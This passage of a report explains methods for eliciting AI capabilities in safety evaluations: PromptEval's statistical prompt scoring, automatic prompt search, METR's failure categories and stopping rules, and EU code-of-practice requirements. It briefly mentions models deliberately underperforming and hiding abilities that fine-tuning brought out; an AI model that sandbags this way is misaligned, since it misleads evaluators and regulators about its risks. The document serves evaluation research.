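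Running every prompt on every question is expensive. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 prompts would take 1.4 million answers. Maia Polo and colleagues developed a method called PromptEval that needs about 2% of these. It borrows a formula from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the ability of students who sat different questions. For prompt i and question j,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

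Here θᵢ measures how well the prompt works for the model, and βⱼ measures how hard the question is. A prompt with θ = 1 gives the model a 73% chance on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2. The method has three steps:

1. It spreads a limited number of tests evenly over the prompts and questions.
2. It finds the values of θ and β that best fit the results. More advanced versions also use features of the prompts, such as colons and line breaks, to estimate θ.
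3. It predicts the missing results and calculates a score for each prompt.

The evaluator can then read off the median prompt's score or any other percentile. In most of the researchers' tests, 200 answers were enough to estimate the median accurately, but estimating scores near the top or bottom of the range usually took more. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know the most that a model can do.

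Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the 95th percentile represents what an expert prompt writer could achieve, but that depends on which prompts are in the pool. Their MMLU prompts differed in layout, and the best of 100 layouts may fall well short of a prompt that an expert wrote for the task. The pool also affects how much variation a test can find. On questions with fixed answers, Kamal and colleagues found that, on average, 94% of paraphrases led to a model's most common answer, compared with 87% of layout changes and 83% of changes to the option labels. To study exemplar style, an evaluator would have to add prompts that vary the length and author of the reasoning, which none of these pools do.

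PromptEval's formula also assumes that a better prompt is better for every question. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested this by comparing the gap between the best and worst templates on individual questions with the gap over a whole dataset. On average, 54% of the gap on individual questions did not come from templates being better or worse across the whole dataset, though some of that 54% may only reflect guessing. PromptEval's estimates are therefore better suited to overall scores than to predicting whether some prompt would let the model solve a particular question.

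NIST, the US standards agency, applied a related family of statistical models to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It reports that these methods often measure a score's uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Researchers who use them still need to choose a suitable pool of prompts.

### Automatic prompt search

A search program can look for the best prompt in a fixed pool or write new ones. To search a pool, it can test all the prompts on a few questions, drop the worst, and test the rest on more questions. Maia Polo and colleagues used their formula to decide which prompts to drop. The prompts they chose came closer to the best in the pool than those an earlier method chose.

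Sadrieh reviews several programs that change the prompt. COPLE replaces words in the instruction according to how much they affect results on a set of trial tasks. BATprompt introduces errors into the input and has the model revise the prompt until the prompt works despite them. The evaluator has to run a new search for a prompt whenever the task changes.

Maia Polo and colleagues found no set of templates that consistently worked best across models, so using one model's best prompt for all of them would favour that model. It would be fairer to search for a prompt separately for each model, using the same number of candidate prompts and development questions each time.

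The International Network accepts searching for prompts automatically instead of writing them by hand. It considers tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. In Hu and Tang's experiment, a prompt's lead was still partly luck even with 256 tuning questions, so a search over hundreds of prompts would ideally use more than the 300 development questions suggested above.

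The AI that judges the answers needs a prompt too. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 differently worded instructions for judging four models of similar ability, and the ranking of the models changed with 36% of the instructions. That test used open-ended answers, and checking an answer against a key should leave less room for judgement. Still, an evaluator who uses a model as the second extractor should set its instructions in advance and have people check a sample of its decisions.

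### When to fine-tune and when to stop

If the score exceeds a danger threshold by more than the margin of error, the evaluator can stop looking for a better prompt, because one wouldn't change the decision. If the score is below the threshold, the evaluator can use the failed answers to decide what to try next.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, divides failures into three groups. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, such as repairing a prompt that cuts off the instructions. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs fall in between, since a fix for one task could cause trouble on another. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause errors on other tasks.

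By this standard, when a model skips steps because its exemplars did, the failure is spurious if longer exemplars, or none, would solve the problem generally. METR would fix spurious failures even if they first appear in the final test. It would try to fix real failures only on the development tasks, and count any that remain in the final test. Evaluators therefore have to read the failed answers, since a score alone doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

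METR also proposes that evaluators can stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing after evaluators have dealt with the five most important causes, they can stop there. They should then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team would later try to prove them wrong. METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses and had not tested the whole procedure when it published them.

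Fine-tuning is worth adding when people who might misuse the model could fine-tune it themselves, when the model fails questions that are much easier than others it gets right, or when the evaluator suspects deliberate underperformance. In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning also brought out hidden programming ability in some models where prompting had failed.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes two common approaches to testing for dangerous abilities. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which has been trained to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. The other is to fine-tune a model for the dangerous task. The first is more convenient, because developers can use the same helpful-only model for many tests. But badly chosen worked examples can still make a helpful-only model perform below its ability, so developers still have to find good prompts.

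### What official guidance requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements. Developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, but those that sign the code agree to follow it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

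*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the code on severe risks, requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation. They must match the elicitation skill of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and software that ordinary users are likely to have. The code lists prompt engineering and fine-tuning as possible methods but doesn't specify how to choose exemplars. It includes varying the prompts as one way to show that a result is sound, and suggests that at least 20 working days are appropriate for most evaluations.

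The code also allows a developer to skip independent outside testing if its model is at least as safe as an approved reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. This is risky if the benchmark prompt suits the new model worse than the reference model, because the new model could then score lower despite being more capable. The code requires a safety margin for measurement error and applies its elicitation rules to these benchmarks too. Developers would need to test several prompts on both models to know whether the margin was wide enough.

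Outsiders may never see the prompts. Developers who sign the code must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Most other guidance is voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own researchers that includes running a pilot study, setting a baseline and trying all the prompting techniques that could improve performance. The researchers also report failed attempts, so that colleagues don't repeat them. In the United States, NIST introduced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The International Network's guide, published in July, builds on that draft.

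Industry guidance is less specific. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* tells evaluators to account for prompt sensitivity, but its example compares a question about making an explosive device with one about homemade fireworks. A model could reasonably answer these differently because the requests are for different things. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample developer policy on METR's website, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins.

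Developers have disclosed little about their prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for their leading models. Anthropic described revising prompts after analysing failures in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind reported prompt engineering in those tests and in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported using prompting where relevant but did not say in which tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The comparison covered 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers may have disclosed more since.

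Even a developer that describes its methods may leave out the prompts that failed. It would help if evaluators preregistered their tests, writing down beforehand which prompts to try, how to choose between them and how to mark the answers. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for this.

### Training models to depend less on the prompt

Developers could also reduce the problem by training models to give the same answer however the user words the question. The simplest method is to include several versions of each instruction in the training data. Sadrieh compared this with more elaborate methods by training four models, two small and two with 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others. Mixing the versions at random gave the highest average score for three of the four models.

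That improved accuracy but didn't reliably make the answers more consistent. Sadrieh found a possible reason. When two versions of an instruction appear together in training, their updates often push the same parameter in opposite directions. This happened for 57% of the parameters in one model, and averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh therefore tested two methods that resolve these conflicts before changing the parameters. In the small models, the methods roughly halved the variation between prompts on individual questions. They had no such advantage in the larger models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters.

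Consistent answers aren't always correct. Sadrieh examined the six questions on which one model's answers had varied most. After training with one of the new methods, a model gave the same answer to four of them with every template, but one of those four answers was wrong. A test with many prompts would show little variation on that question, although the model might solve it with an exemplar that the test didn't include.

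The training also left a large gap between the best and worst templates, from 34% to 57% of the average score depending on the model. Outside evaluators can't rely on this approach anyway, because they have to test the model the developer gives them, and training it to be less sensitive would change it.

### Does more elicitation make scores incomparable?

If one team spends a day looking for a good prompt and another spends six months, the difference between their scores partly reflects how long each team searched. This is a serious objection to replacing public prompts with whatever works best. Comparisons over time have the same problem, because evaluators get better at drawing out what models can do and could mistake their own progress for the models'.

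One solution is to standardise the search for a prompt instead of the prompt itself. In the procedure above, every model gets the same four kinds of prompt, the same questions and the same number of generations, but the final prompt can differ. An evaluator with more money could report the score at several levels of effort, such as the public prompt, the best of the four prompts, an automatic search and fine-tuning, so that readers could compare models at the same level. This still wouldn't be perfectly fair, because the same methods may suit one model better than another.

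METR recommends testing the whole procedure on a reference model to check that the result is reasonable. When evaluators improve their methods, they can also retest an older model. If its score rises from 50% to 60% with the new methods, they shouldn't treat a newer model's 60% with those methods as evidence that it is more capable.

Under the EU code, how much effort a safety test needs depends on what people who might misuse the model could do. A lone amateur is likely to try fewer methods than a well-funded group. An evaluator who stops at a public prompt assumes that nobody will try anything better, which is hard to defend when testing four prompts takes only 3,200 generations.
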